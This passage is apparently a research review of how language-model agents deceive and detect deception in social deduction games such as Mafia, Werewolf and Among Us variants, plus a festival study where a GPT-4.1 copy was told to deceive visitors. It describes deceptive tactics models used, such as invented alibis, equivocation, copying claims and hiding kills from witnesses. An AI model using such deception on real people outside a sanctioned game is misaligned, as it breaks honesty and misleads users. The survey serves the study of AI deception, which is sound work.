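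Here $q$ is the chance that the vote hits a mafia member, $m/n$ is the share of mafia among the living players, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The parameter $\theta$ describes how much better or worse than random the group votes, with 0 meaning no difference. With two mafia among eight players, a random vote hits one 25% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 3. A $\theta$ of 0.7 doubles those odds and raises the chance to 40%, while a $\theta$ of −0.7 halves them and lowers it to about 14%.

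This separates the accuracy of each vote from the length of the game. A small advantage per vote adds up over many days, so it raises the citizens' win rate more in a large group. Raising $\theta$ by 0.1 from its random-play value adds about five points to that rate with 16 players and three mafia, and about eight points with 100 players and seven mafia.

### Broadcast beats silence, and turn-taking mostly doesn't

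Groups that used broadcast found the mafia more accurately than silent groups in all nine compositions tested, from 8 to 46 players. The advantage in $\theta$ ranged from 0.35 to 1.05, which multiplies the odds of hitting a mafia member by 1.4 to 2.9. All nine differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 46 players and five mafia, the citizens won 70% of games under broadcast and 29% in silence.

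Random eliminations would give those citizens about 44%. In silent games they did much worse than this baseline, and this happened in six of the nine compositions. The mafia know one another, so they can avoid voting for their partners. In silent games, less than 1% of a mafia member's votes went to a partner, compared with the 16% expected by chance. The mafia also choose whom to kill at night, and citizens who had just voted for a mafia member were killed more often than others. Comparing talking groups only with the random baseline would not show that silence favours the mafia.

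Under turn-taking, players make the same number of statements, but the gain over silence mostly disappears. These groups did clearly worse than broadcast groups in seven of the nine compositions and clearly better than silent groups in only three. With two mafia among 16 players, they did worse than silent groups, although that result is uncertain. The number of mafia that makes a 16-player game even is about 3.7 under broadcast, 2.6 with random eliminations, 2.4 in silence and 2.2 under turn-taking.

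Players who make statements also produce more text before they vote, which might help them think. To check this, Huang and Xiao gave some players a private turn for analysis in place of a public statement. The private turn didn't improve results in either of the two sets of games where they tried it. Public statements therefore seem to help because players read what the others say, although the two conditions didn't use equal amounts of computation.

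### "I am a citizen"

In the first games of each chain, before any notes exist, one thing players read in those statements is whether someone claims to be a citizen. Under broadcast, 91% of citizens made this claim on the first day, but only 30% of the mafia did. Although anyone can make the claim and nobody can check it, not making it was strong evidence of being mafia. At these rates, in a game with 13 citizens and three mafia, about 1.2 citizens and 2.1 mafia would not make the claim, so a player who doesn't make it would be mafia about 64% of the time, compared with 19% for a random player.

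The first vote hit a mafia member in 13 of 23 such games, three times the rate expected by chance. Huang and Xiao estimate that the missing claim explains about 40% of the difference in how players voted on mafia and citizens, so other cues also mattered.

Under turn-taking, the first vote hit a mafia member in one of 23 matched games, when about four would be expected by chance. Mafia members claimed to be citizens 2% of the time when they had heard nobody else do so, and 39% of the time once they had heard three such claims. A player who speaks late can hear how ordinary citizens are talking that day and copy them, which broadcast prevents.

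The cue depends on the mafia lying badly, since the rules let them make the same claim in every game. A model that always made that claim would remove the cue on the first day. Part of broadcast's advantage in these first games may therefore be specific to Haiku 4.5. Huang and Xiao ran one chain of 30 games in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the mafia against Haiku citizens. The citizens' win rate fell by about 22 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 42 points.

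### How the citizens gave up their best clue

The cue didn't last, because by the second and third generations only 21% of citizens still announced their role. That share later settled at 13%. Mafia members almost never made the claim any more (only 4 of 935 late claimers were mafia), so a player who made it was almost certainly a citizen. But not making the claim no longer revealed much, because most citizens didn't make it either. In the 16-player example, a player who doesn't make the claim is now mafia about 21% of the time, barely above the 19% for a random player. The accuracy of the first vote fell from 3.0 times chance to 1.7 and then to 1.2.

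Citizens may keep quiet to protect themselves. The mafia killed citizens who announced their role about 37% more often than expected, so each citizen is somewhat safer saying nothing, but the group loses its clue. A similar lesson, that players who analyse the game get killed, appeared in 28% of the players' broadcast notes early on and in 73% later.

But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Citizens stopped making the claim in the second generation, while half of the chains whose notes ever discussed the matter first did so at generation 19 or later. Even second-generation citizens whose notes didn't mention role claims made them only 19% of the time. Huang and Xiao can't rule out that merely receiving a page of strategy notes makes the model play more guardedly.

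The researchers tested the notes by giving them to players in 40 new games with 16 players and three mafia. Players with blank notes behaved like those in the first generation. Among them, 95% of citizens made the claim, and the citizens won 31 of the 40 games, compared with about 17 expected from random eliminations. All six sets of notes from generation 60 suppressed the claim, and groups using them identified the mafia less accurately than groups with blank notes, though the difference was clear for only five of the six sets.

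This cue can't account for the whole advantage of broadcast. The claims had mostly disappeared by the third generation, and the nine comparisons with silence pool all generations. Citizens still voted against the mafia more often than chance under broadcast in all nine compositions, so the players must have found other evidence in the statements.

How much a player reveals by leaving something out depends on what the others usually say. In the first generation, not saying "I am a citizen" was suspicious because nearly every citizen said it. Once most citizens had stopped saying it, leaving it out meant almost nothing. An experimenter who replays a game with and without the sentence therefore measures its effect only for players with those habits.

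### Copied statements and exposed first speakers

Under turn-taking, players kept copying each other's role claims in later generations. Citizens claimed a role 0.5% of the time when they had heard no claim that day, and 41% of the time when they had. For mafia members, the figures were 0.03% and 24%. Mafia members made 221 first-day claims after the opening turn, and 220 of them followed someone else's claim.

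Votes also became less accurate. Huang and Xiao call a day a landslide when at least three quarters of the votes fall on one player. Landslides were about equally common under the two rules, but the targets were very different.

| | Broadcast | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Days that end in a landslide | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Landslides that hit mafia, relative to chance | 2.53 times | 1.08 times |
| Other votes that hit mafia, relative to chance | 1.06 times | 0.82 times |
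| Later statements that name the first speaker | 18% | 49% |
| How often the group eliminates the first speaker, relative to chance | 1.00 times | 1.66 times |

When a broadcast group agrees strongly, its members have reached the same suspicion from statements that nobody could adapt to the others, whereas agreement under turn-taking may only mean that they heard one another. Nobody speaks first under broadcast, so the last two rows use the program's internal order there as a check. The result of exactly 1.00 suggests that the higher figure under turn-taking comes from speaking first, not from an error in the calculation.

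The first speaker is an easy target because everyone else can comment on what they said, and in this version of turn-taking each player speaks only once a day, so the first speaker can't answer. The group's tendency to eliminate first speakers hurts the citizens in two ways. Most first speakers are citizens because most players are, and the group eliminated citizens who spoke first at 1.72 times the chance rate, compared with 1.25 times for mafia members who spoke first.

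Players repeated an opening accusation more often under turn-taking than under broadcast, but they voted for the accused less often. When the day's first statement accused someone, players named that person in 84% of later statements under turn-taking and 62% under broadcast. The accused received 34% of votes under turn-taking and 43% under broadcast. A researcher who used repetitions to measure persuasion would therefore wrongly conclude that accusations were more persuasive under turn-taking.

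These figures describe what happened in the recorded games. Huang and Xiao did not vary copying or the first speaker's position separately. They estimate that landslides account for about two fifths of the accuracy lost under turn-taking, and ordinary days for the rest.

### Seventy players and a detective

If every player read every statement, a 70-player game would overflow the context window, so each player read a random 8 or 12 of the others' statements each day. Groups reading 8 statements identified the mafia less accurately than silent groups, with a difference in $\theta$ of −0.47, and their citizens won 10 of 40 games, compared with 16 for the silent groups. Accuracy also seemed lower in groups reading 12 statements, but the difference could be due to chance, and their citizens won 18 of 40 games.

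Huang and Xiao repeated the test with 46 players to check whether limited reading might do harm at any group size. Groups reading 8 or 12 statements did slightly better than silent ones, though neither difference was clear on its own. Limited reading had a clearly worse effect at 70 players than at 46, at both levels of reading, but the reason is uncertain. Eight statements are about 18% of what the others say in a 46-player game and about 12% in a 70-player game, so players in the larger group also read a smaller share. Each condition at 70 players also comes from a single chain of 40 games. These results don't show how well 70 players would do if they could read everything.

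In another variant, with 26 players and four mafia, one citizen was a detective who learned one player's role each night. In theory, this should help the citizens a great deal. Braverman and colleagues proved that the two sides are evenly matched without a detective when the number of mafia grows only with the square root of the group's size, and that a single detective lets the citizens hold out against a mafia that makes up a fixed share of the group. But their proof assumes that citizens can vote anonymously and send one another private messages.

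Huang and Xiao's detectives could speak only in public. When detectives announced their role, the mafia killed them the following night in 40 of 46 cases. Citizens won 65% of games with a detective and 61% without one, a difference that could be chance. No mafia member pretended to be the detective in 120 games. The detectives' main problem was therefore being killed, while seers in many Werewolf games also have to compete with impostors for the group's trust.

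### Does the order of speaking matter in other games?

Nearly all of Huang and Xiao's evidence comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, writing at most 80 words a day. A model that reasons before it speaks might copy less or lie better. A second round of discussion, as in Game Arena, would let the first speaker reply. The players were also copies of the same model, so they shared habits from the start, which may be why a convention such as the role claim could work without anyone proposing it. A memory fault affected 549 of the games, but excluding those games doesn't change the nine results for broadcast and silence.

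Other studies, covering more models, confirm that speaking order affects results, but not always in the same direction. In Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia games, played by ten models, speaking last helped both the mafioso and the detective. Mafiosos won 41.5% of the games in which they spoke last and 35.4% overall. The overall figure includes the games in which they spoke last, so the gap between speaking last and speaking earlier is larger, about nine points for mafiosos and eleven for detectives. Villagers gained nothing from speaking last. The mafioso and the detective are competing to persuade a single listener, and the last one to speak can answer the other without facing a reply.

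Fu, in *Who's the Impostor?* (2025), used a different game, in which three players share a secret word and a fourth has a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who has the odd one. Over 90,720 games among nine models, speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chances by 1.1 percentage points, even though an impostor who speaks late has heard more descriptions and could use them to blend in. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what the copying in Mafia would suggest.

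Speaking order also matters when nobody has a secret role. In *When Order Matters* (2026), two weaker models and a stronger one debate a question in turn and settle it by majority. When the stronger model spoke first rather than last, it had 21 points more influence on the final answer, and the group's answers were more accurate. Speaking first seems to draw attention in both settings, which gives the speaker influence in a cooperative debate but can get the speaker eliminated in Mafia.

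Few tests with full Werewolf rules isolate the effect of speaking order. For instance, when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fixed the order in Game Arena, they changed the rule for ties at the same time.

Researchers often rotate or randomise the order of turns to make a comparison fair. This stops one model from always having the better seat, but later statements can still depend on earlier ones. Huang and Xiao drew the starting seat and direction at random every day, and their players still copied one another.

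### The price of a clear sequence

Turn-taking makes attribution easier than broadcast does, but in Huang and Xiao's games, messages also revealed less about their speakers under turn-taking. If Ada claims to be a villager after three others have done so, the log shows exactly what she had heard, but her claim is weak evidence of anything except that she heard theirs. Under broadcast, each statement shows what its author chose to say without an example to copy.

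A result from one of these games should therefore be attributed to the game and its speaking rule together. If a model detects wolves poorly under turn-taking, it may be poor at detection, or the wolves may have had better material to imitate. Running the same matched games under broadcast would help to separate these explanations. The speaking rule may also affect persuasion. The belief-shift study found that models readily accept accusations from a wolf they trust, but its wolves spoke in turn, so they could fit each accusation to what other players had just said. Huang and Xiao don't directly show whether accusations written without seeing those remarks would persuade as well, because they measured votes and not the effect of single accusations on belief. They also didn't test bidding or chat without turns, where players can both copy others and choose when to do it.

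## What is lost when players talk but do not see, move or act?

The speaking rules compared so far differ in when players may talk, but players in Werewolf and Avalon do little in front of one another besides talk and vote. They have no location in the game, so nobody can ask where Ben was when Eva died.

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that text-only games leave out a large part of deception. They cite classifications of deception among primates and in warfare, which include movement and staged behaviour, and research on small children, who lay false trails before they can lie reliably. A wolf in a text game can't walk away from a body, pretend to be busy or wait for a witness to leave.

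In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) object that players in such games have little physical evidence to be right or wrong about. If Finn says that Ben seems suspicious, it is hard to tell whether Finn noticed something or just produced a plausible sentence. A claim like "Ben seemed nervous" can't be refuted from the record of a Werewolf game, as "I am the seer" can be.

Both groups responded by building environments based on Among Us, a video game that combines talk with movement.

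### How Among Us works

Most players in Among Us are crewmates, who complete small tasks at fixed places on a map. The informed minority are the impostors, who have no real tasks and try to kill the crewmates. During the task phase everyone moves around, and each player sees only what is nearby. A player can start a meeting by reporting a body or by calling an emergency meeting. The survivors then discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject, after which the tasks resume. The crew wins by finishing all the tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win once they equal the crewmates in number.

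Suppose Ben kills Eva in the electrical room and walks to the medical bay while Ada, the other impostor, pretends to work at a console. At the meeting, Ben says he was in the medical bay the whole time. If Gus saw him arrive there late, Gus knows he is lying. In Werewolf, only a player with a special role could know anything comparable. Ben also has to prepare his lie before anyone speaks, by choosing when to kill and who sees him afterwards.

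### Movement without talk, and talk on video

Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind made an early version of the criticism in *Hidden Agenda* (2022). They noted that researchers usually represented social deduction games as turn-based games with few possible moves, which limits how players can cooperate or deceive. In their own game, four crewmates collect fuel on a two-dimensional map, and an impostor can freeze them with a short-range beam. The agents have no language, so their only explicit way to communicate is through public votes, which they can cast and change during the 25 time steps of each voting phase.

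The agents learned by trial and error. In three of ten training runs, the crew came to win mainly by voting out the impostor, and in two mainly by finishing the task. The impostor dominated the other five. In the runs where the task decided most games, crewmates tended to move in pairs, and partners tended to vote alike. The runs won by voting show that agents can learn to find an impostor without talking. But the same five agents trained together in fixed roles for a billion steps, so the crewmates may have learned the habits of one particular impostor.

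*Werewolf Among Us* (2022) includes video as well as transcripts of people playing in groups of four to six. Researchers use it to predict the players' persuasion strategies and the outcome of their deductions. They can use it to test how well a model interprets these scenes, but not how an agent would behave, because no agent plays in them.

### Among Us in text

Language-model agents can also play Among Us in text. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports 1,100 games among copies of the model Llama 3.2, with four to eight players and varying numbers of impostors. At each step, an agent reads which players and tasks are in its room and chooses an action from a menu. It can move or do a task, and an impostor can also kill or use a hidden passage. At meetings, the agents speak for three rounds and then vote privately.

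Another model, Gemini, sorted their statements into types of deception. Of the statements that counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal wording that misleads without being literally false. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% concealed something, while the rest were missing or unclassifiable. Neither the type of deception nor the amount of talk predicted who won. Crews did better when their discussions ended in ejections.

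Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training which penalises false statements pushes models towards ambiguity. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that players rarely stated facts, so they had few opportunities to state false ones. In a separate analysis, 98% of all statements were directives, such as a proposal to check a room together. Impostors asserted facts in only 1.7% of their statements and crewmates in 0.5%.

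Gemini's labels matched human coders' on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but the researchers don't report checking the labels against where the speakers had been. Equivocation was the most common label for crewmates too, so it evidently covers vague speech by players with nothing to hide. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections have more meetings, and therefore more statements of any kind.

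The criticism of text-only games applies only partly here, because these impostors could wait until they were alone with a victim and leave the room afterwards. Milkowski and Weninger analysed what the agents said in meetings and acknowledge that they left out nonverbal cues, so some of what is missing is due to their analysis rather than the text format.

### Among Us in Minecraft

Ahn and colleagues built MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us inside the block-building game Minecraft, to study speech and behaviour together. Its eight players, two of them impostors, are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Each agent sees from its character's viewpoint and acts by writing short programs, such as one that makes the character walk up to a player, attack and run away. To complete a task, a crewmate must stand at a station while a visible animation plays, so others can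 see who appears to be working. Bodies stay where they fell until the next meeting. If neither side has won after 200 steps, the impostors win.

Two of the researchers separately went through the logs of 48 matches to describe how the impostors deceived other players, then combined their lists into 23 types of act, 11 non-verbal and 12 verbal. A student from outside the team, who had not seen the list, studied five of the matches and produced 16 categories. Eight of the 23 types matched one of these categories exactly, eleven matched partly or fell within a broader category, and four had no counterpart.

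The researchers then used a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the labelling so that they could analyse many more matches. On the original 48 matches, the model's agreement with a human annotator was 0.71, compared with 0.79 between the two humans, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

In one match, timing was part of the deception. After the group wrongly ejected a crewmate, the two impostors stopped killing for eight steps because, as they noted in their private plans, another death could hasten the crew's victory. They pretended to do tasks and kept following possible victims until one impostor killed again. At the next meeting, they turned the group against the player who had reported the body. Wolves in Werewolf get one kill each night at a fixed point, so they have no comparable choice about when to kill.

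### How much the harness matters

Ahn and colleagues built a harness with interchangeable parts to separate its influence from the model's, and used it in 192 matches. The impostors had one of two kinds of memory, planned one step at a time or with a longer strategy, did or didn't reflect after meetings, and received prompts with or without tactical advice. Each of the 16 combinations played three matches against each of two kinds of crew, and this whole set was run once with GPT-4.1-mini in every seat and once with Qwen3.6-27B.

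| Impostor setting with more wins | Alternative | Impostor wins out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of recent events | Running estimate of beliefs about each player | 47 against 40 |
| Long-term strategy | One step at a time | 48 against 39 |
| Reflection after meetings | No reflection | 48 against 39 |
| Rules only in the prompt | Tactical advice in the prompt | 47 against 40 |

None of these differences is significant at the 5% level. The researchers call the differences for planning and reflection marginally significant, using a one-sided test and a 10% threshold. When they repeated the comparison with two more models, the first three differences pointed the same way, but the difference between prompts reversed. The gains from planning and reflection were only about two percentage points for each model, or roughly one match in 48.

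The crew's harness had a clearer effect. When GPT-4.1-mini played every seat, the impostors won 60% of matches against crews that tracked beliefs and planned one step at a time, but only 25% against crews with a plain memory and a long-term strategy. With 48 matches against each kind of crew, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For Qwen3.6-27B, the same change raised the impostors' win rate from 44% to 52%, which could easily be chance. A crew's harness can greatly change how successful its opponents appear, and a change that helps one model's crew may not help another's.

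### Did the unspoken acts win the games?

In a second experiment, Ahn and colleagues limited the harness settings to four combinations and had 12 models play 1,152 matches. Each model played impostor against every model, including itself. Models that won often as impostors also tended to win as crewmates (correlation 0.71). Gemini 3 Flash was the best impostor, winning 70.8% of its matches in that role, while Qwen3.5-9B and a small Gemma 4 model each won 36.5%.

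The researchers then labelled the deceptive acts of the three best and three worst impostors. The table shows how strongly the number of each kind of act in a match was associated with an impostor win, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

| Kind of act | Examples | 192 harness matches | 576 matches by six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit and killing | Stalking, checking for witnesses, fleeing | +0.29 | +0.21 |
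| Reporting | Ignoring a body, reporting one's own kill | +0.27 | +0.19 |
| Falsification | Inventing an alibi or a sighting | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Equivocation | Conceding a small point, "trust me" | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Camouflage | Pretending to do a task, wandering about | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Concealment | Hedging, voting against one's own words | −0.04 | −0.03 |

In both sets of matches, the two strongest associations with winning are for non-verbal acts. Among single acts in the harness matches, killing after checking for witnesses had the strongest association (+0.43), followed by fleeing after a kill (+0.41). The verbal act with the strongest association was turning a player's own words against them (+0.21). Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception does.

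But the harness builds in the two leading acts. Before every kill, it makes the agent look behind for witnesses and then ahead for the target. It also provides a scripted escape and adds a line describing that escape to the private log that the labelling model reads. The labelling model labelled 618 kills "witness-aware" in 192 matches, or 3.2 per match. In ten other matches with the same two models and the standard settings, impostors averaged between 3.0 and 3.4 kills per match. The number of witness-aware acts therefore seems to reflect little more than the number of kills, and impostors who kill more crewmates naturally win more often.

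Meetings also rarely won these matches for the crew. Crews won 105 of the 192 matches, 98 by completing tasks and only seven by voting out the impostors. With GPT-4.1-mini, no crew won by vote. Impostors who face such weak detectives gain little from lying well, although persuading the group to eject a crewmate still helps them. Talk might matter more if crews were better at finding impostors.

The best and worst impostors differed most in how often they pretended to do tasks. The top three did so an average of 12.6 times per match, compared with 1.9 times for the bottom three. But the comparison covers only six models, and the correlation of 0.72 across them could be chance. Kimi K2.5, the second-best impostor, faked tasks only 3.8 times per match and relied more on false statements. The impostors' planning prompt also recommends fake tasks, even in the version without other tactical advice,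 so the count partly measures how readily a model follows that suggestion.

Ahn and colleagues warn that some of these acts may just be good play, and that the results describe deception within the game. The study shows that agents combine misleading behaviour with misleading talk, which a transcript of the meetings alone would not show, but the claim that behaviour matters more than talk is much less well supported.

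### What happened when impostors had only first-person vision

In all the matches described so far, the agents' prompts listed the last known position of every other player, in addition to what their own character could see. The program updated these positions even when players were behind walls or far beyond normal sight, so an impostor couldn't hide from a crewmate just by turning a corner.

The researchers added this information because the game did not work without it. In ten matches, five with each of the two models, the impostors had to rely on their own view, with no memory of positions from earlier steps, and they killed nobody. GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as impostor fell from 40% to zero. Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 40% to 20%, and its one win came when time ran out. The impostors rarely had a victim in view, and when they did, they lost track of it as soon as it went around a corner. GPT-4.1-mini's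 matches had no bodies to report and no meetings, so the impostors had no occasion to lie.

Two further tests, also of five matches each, separated the causes. When GPT-4.1-mini had positions only for players within 36 blocks, it made 2.0 kills per match but won no matches. When it had the full list of positions but no images, it made 0.2 kills per match. The second result is less informative than it looks, because the harness requires the model to confirm the target and check for witnesses in an image before it kills, which an agent without images can't do reliably even if it knows where everyone is.

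This collapse shows how poorly two modest models navigated with this harness, and stronger models might do better. It also means that in the main results, the agents judge some scenes by sight but navigate with information that no human player would have.

### Embodied games have rounds too

One might expect a game with movement to dispense with fixed rounds, but the environments in this section all keep some of them.

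| Environment | What an agent perceives | Timing of actions | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Image of its surroundings, and the votes | Agents can act at every time step | 25 steps of public voting, no talk |
| Text Among Us | Text | Agents act one after another | Three rounds of statements, then a vote |
| MineAmongUs | First-person images and a list of positions | Agents act together, then wait until all have finished | Up to three turns each, then a vote |
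| QUACK | Two drawn images and a text summary | One action each per step, in random order | A set number of rounds, then a vote |

In MineAmongUs, every agent starts its program at the same moment, and the next step begins only when the slowest one has finished or run out of time. Thinking quickly therefore gives an agent no advantage, and no agent can react halfway through another's action. The designers also chose turn-taking for meetings, partly because it gives "cleanly attributable utterances" for later analysis. Turn-taking limits agents' freedom to choose when to speak, which many designers of Werewolf experiments accept for the same reason.

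Whether a game has fixed rounds is therefore a separate choice from whether its players can see and move. A text game can let anyone speak at any moment. A game in a three-dimensional world can make players take turns, so critics who want agents to see and move don't have to give up turns.

### Checking what players say against where they went

QUACK is simpler than MineAmongUs and is based on Goose Goose Duck, a relative of Among Us. Five Geese do tasks in ten connected rooms, and one Duck tries to kill them. Time advances in steps called ticks. Agents receive a map that doesn't show the other players, a picture of their own room and a written summary. Between meetings, they can talk to others in the same room.

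Yuan and colleagues use the game's log to check what the players say in meetings:

1. The program records every event in the game, from which the researchers reconstruct where each player was at every tick and whom they could see.
2. After the game, GPT-5.5 breaks each statement into separate claims. A claim can concern a location or route, a sighting, an activity, an accusation or the defence of another player.
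3. Fixed rules convert a phrase such as "this round" into a range of ticks and compare the claim with the log. They classify it as true, false, true of a different room, true only briefly, or impossible to verify.
4. For an accusation, the rules check whether the target was the Duck and whether the accuser had some first-hand basis for it. If not, they check whether anyone had already named the target in that meeting.

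If Gus says that he spent the round in the medical bay and saw Ben there, his statement becomes two claims, one of which can be true while the other is false. Only splitting statements into claims requires a language model. A person who reviewed 200 random claims disagreed with the result for one. In a separate check of 20 statements, GPT-5.5 found 220 of the 223 claims that a person had found.

The researchers ran 270 games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, in every pairing of models as Geese and Duck. On average, 15.1% of the Geese's checkable claims about locations and sightings were false. Geese have no reason to lie about these, so most of the false claims are probably mistakes. One Goose described in detail watching another player leave a room, though that player was already dead.

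Such mistakes make lies harder to spot, even though physical evidence gives players more to argue about. On average, 22.1% of the Duck's checkable claims were false. If four Geese and a Duck meet after the first killing and all make the same number of claims, roughly three quarters of the false ones come from Geese. This estimate is approximate because the two rates cover slightly different kinds of claim. A player who catches Finn in a false statement about his whereabouts has therefore learned much less than a Werewolf player who catches him falsely claiming to be the seer.

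### How far to trust the numbers

The rules are consistent, but the measured rate of false claims depends heavily on which model splits the statements into claims. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 for this step, the share of false spatial claims in the same 30 games rose from 12.4% to 21.4% overall and from 20.5% to 30.0% for Ducks. Claude also found 71.6 claims per game, compared with 60.4 for GPT-5.5, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5 having missed only 3 claims in 223.

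The averages may also be too low. The reported shares of true and false Duck claims add up to only 50% when Claude played both sides, compared with 100% when it played the Duck against GPT-5.5. One likely explanation is that games in which the Duck made no checkable claim counted as zero for both shares.

The results on accusations barely changed when a different model split up the statements. In the full set of games, 45.0% of accusations had a first-hand basis, 43.4% followed an earlier accusation of the same player, and 11.5% had neither kind of support. The test for a first-hand basis is lenient, because having seen the target can be enough, even if the target did nothing suspicious. An accusation with neither kind of support can still be reasonable. In the researchers' example, a Goose that had met nobody suspected Bob because of his route and its timing, which is a sensible way to use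 other players' reports.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the Ducks lied crudely, based on the finding that only 1.3% of their deceptive claims were near misses. But they count a claim as a near miss only if it concerns duration and was true only briefly, such as a claim to have been in a room "the whole time". The score doesn't include misleading omissions, although the Duck's prompt recommends them. A lie that is easy to detect from the complete log may also go undetected in the game if nobody else was in the room. The researchers acknowledge that measuring how convincing a lie is would require opponents who respond to it, and suggest games with people.

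The group ejected the Duck in 75.2% of meetings where the Duck told a checkable lie. The researchers call this the lie detection rate, but the group may have had other reasons for its vote. The researchers don't report how often the group ejected the Duck in meetings where the Duck told no such lie, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the lie gave the Duck away.

### What the log adds to turns

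The checks in QUACK depend more on a record of the game world than on pictures. When GPT-5.5 played 30 games with only the written summary, the Geese won 80.0%, compared with 76.7% with images. Without images, they moved less efficiently and false spatial claims rose from 12.4% to 17.4%, but the researchers could still check the claims. A text game that tracks rooms and sightings can therefore answer much of the objection that players' words have nothing to refer to, although it can't test whether an agent would recognise suspicious behaviour by sight.

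Researchers can use the log to connect a statement to what the speaker had seen and done, while the order of turns and the probes between them help connect it to a change in the listener. Both methods can be used in the same game, as in the simplified Among Us where Sarkar and colleagues probed players after every message.

Movement also adds a possible cause for each vote. Suppose Finn accuses Ben, and Gus then votes for Ben. In Werewolf, an experimenter would look for the reason in the conversation and earlier votes. In QUACK, the log may show that Gus had seen Ben walk away from the room where Eva died. Gus might then have voted for Ben even if Finn had said nothing. A probe just before the meeting would show whether Gus already suspected Ben.

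## Do findings from these games hold in open-ended settings?

Werewolf would still differ from most of social life even if players could walk around, watch one another and speak whenever they liked. The rules assign each player a goal and allow some of them to lie. After a few rounds someone wins, and what the players did to one another no longer matters. An open-ended setting has no fixed phases, fixed set of moves or defined winner, and nothing determines in advance what participants want, whether they may lie or when their actions stop mattering.

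### Two teams with opposite goals

In the belief-shift study, an accusation from a distrusted player made the closed models less suspicious of its target. That is good play in a game with two teams, but in an office a distrusted colleague might accuse someone out of rivalry, and the accused person might still be dishonest for unrelated reasons. A model that reasoned there as it does in Werewolf would clear that person on almost no evidence.

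Persuasion is also simpler when players are on opposed teams. All the villagers want to exile a wolf, so a villager who accepts Cleo's argument that someone is a wolf has little reason not to vote with her. In a negotiation, Gus may believe everything Cleo tells him and still refuse her offer because its terms are bad for him. A message that changes beliefs may therefore affect behaviour much less in settings where people's interests only partly overlap than it does in a game.

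### Lying with permission

According to truth-default theory, which *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites as background, people accept what they hear as honest unless something makes them suspicious. Werewolf players are suspicious before anyone speaks, because they know from the rules that somebody will lie. A model that is good at finding liars in the game might not look for them in ordinary conversation.

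Lies are also rarer in most conversations than in these games. Cui and colleagues asked five language models to judge from a single statement whether a wolf or an ordinary villager had made it. The best model was right 70.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. Suppose a detector that is 70% accurate on both honest and deceptive messages reads 1,000 messages, 10 of them deceptive. It catches seven of the deceptive messages but also flags 297 honest ones, so about 98% of the messages it flags are honest.

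*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) had visitors to an Italian science festival question two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime, with up to four questions for each copy. One copy was told to answer truthfully. The other was allowed to deceive but could tell the truth whenever that seemed more convincing.

In 415 completed sessions, the visitors identified the deceiver 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical model based only on the style of the answers was right 75.6% of the time. The deceiver asked the visitor three times as many questions in return as the truthful copy did, and it hedged in more of its answers (29.8% against 16.6%). Visitors who accused a copy directly did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that these visitors were confirming a suspicion instead of testing it.

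The visitors still knew that exactly one of the two was the deceiver, which people rarely know outside a game. The experiment also can't show how a model would deceive without permission. The hedging and the returned questions may reflect how GPT-4.1 carries out this particular instruction.

### Relationships, stakes and endings

When a game of Werewolf ends, the players usually get new roles and start again, so a player who lied as a wolf faces no later consequences. A colleague who lies may lose people's trust for years. That risk could make people lie less often, but a lie from a trusted person could also do more damage. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the controls in their Werewolf study may miss strategies that rely on coalitions or a longer time horizon.

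The stakes could change how much evidence people require before accusing someone. Villagers have to vote every day, and exiling an innocent player only lowers their chance of winning. Outside a game, someone can lose a job over a false accusation, and the people deciding can often wait for more evidence. A model that accuses readily in Werewolf may be playing well, so its behavior there is weak evidence that it would accuse people carelessly elsewhere.

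A game's defined end also affects what agents learn. Zhang and colleagues trained a model in one Avalon role at a time and rewarded it only for winning. Of the four roles they tried, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The trained model learned to say very little before its final guess at Merlin's identity, often just agreeing briefly with the others. This is sensible when one late decision can win the game, but an agent would gain little from the same habit in a setting without a final guess.

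### What happens to attribution without rounds

*Project Sid* (2024), a well-known open-ended simulation by the company Altera, places between ten and more than a thousand language-model agents in Minecraft, where they gather goods, talk, take up occupations and spread ideas. In one experiment, a rule required the agents to pay part of their goods as tax. A few agents, called influencers, argued for or against the tax. The group could vote to change the rule, and the researchers measured how much the agents paid.

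Suppose that Ada is an influencer and tells Gus that the tax is unfair. To find out whether she persuaded him, an experimenter would go through the same steps as in Werewolf, but most of them are harder:

1. The program logs the remark. It can record Ada's words, who was near enough to hear them, what Gus owned and what he paid. This record can be as complete as a Werewolf log.
2. The experimenter chooses an outcome. Gus might agree with Ada aloud, vote to keep the tax and then pay less than he owes. Nobody wins or loses, so the experimenter has to decide which of these counts as persuasion.
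3. The experimenter looks for other causes. Agents talk and act at the same time, so before the next payment Gus may have heard several other opinions and seen a neighbour pay nothing. A probe before and after Ada's remark would help only if nothing else reached Gus in between.
4. The experimenter replays the simulation without the remark. Small random differences in where the agents walk change whom they meet, and these differences accumulate. There is also no final vote at which to stop, so the experimenter has to choose how long to wait for an effect.

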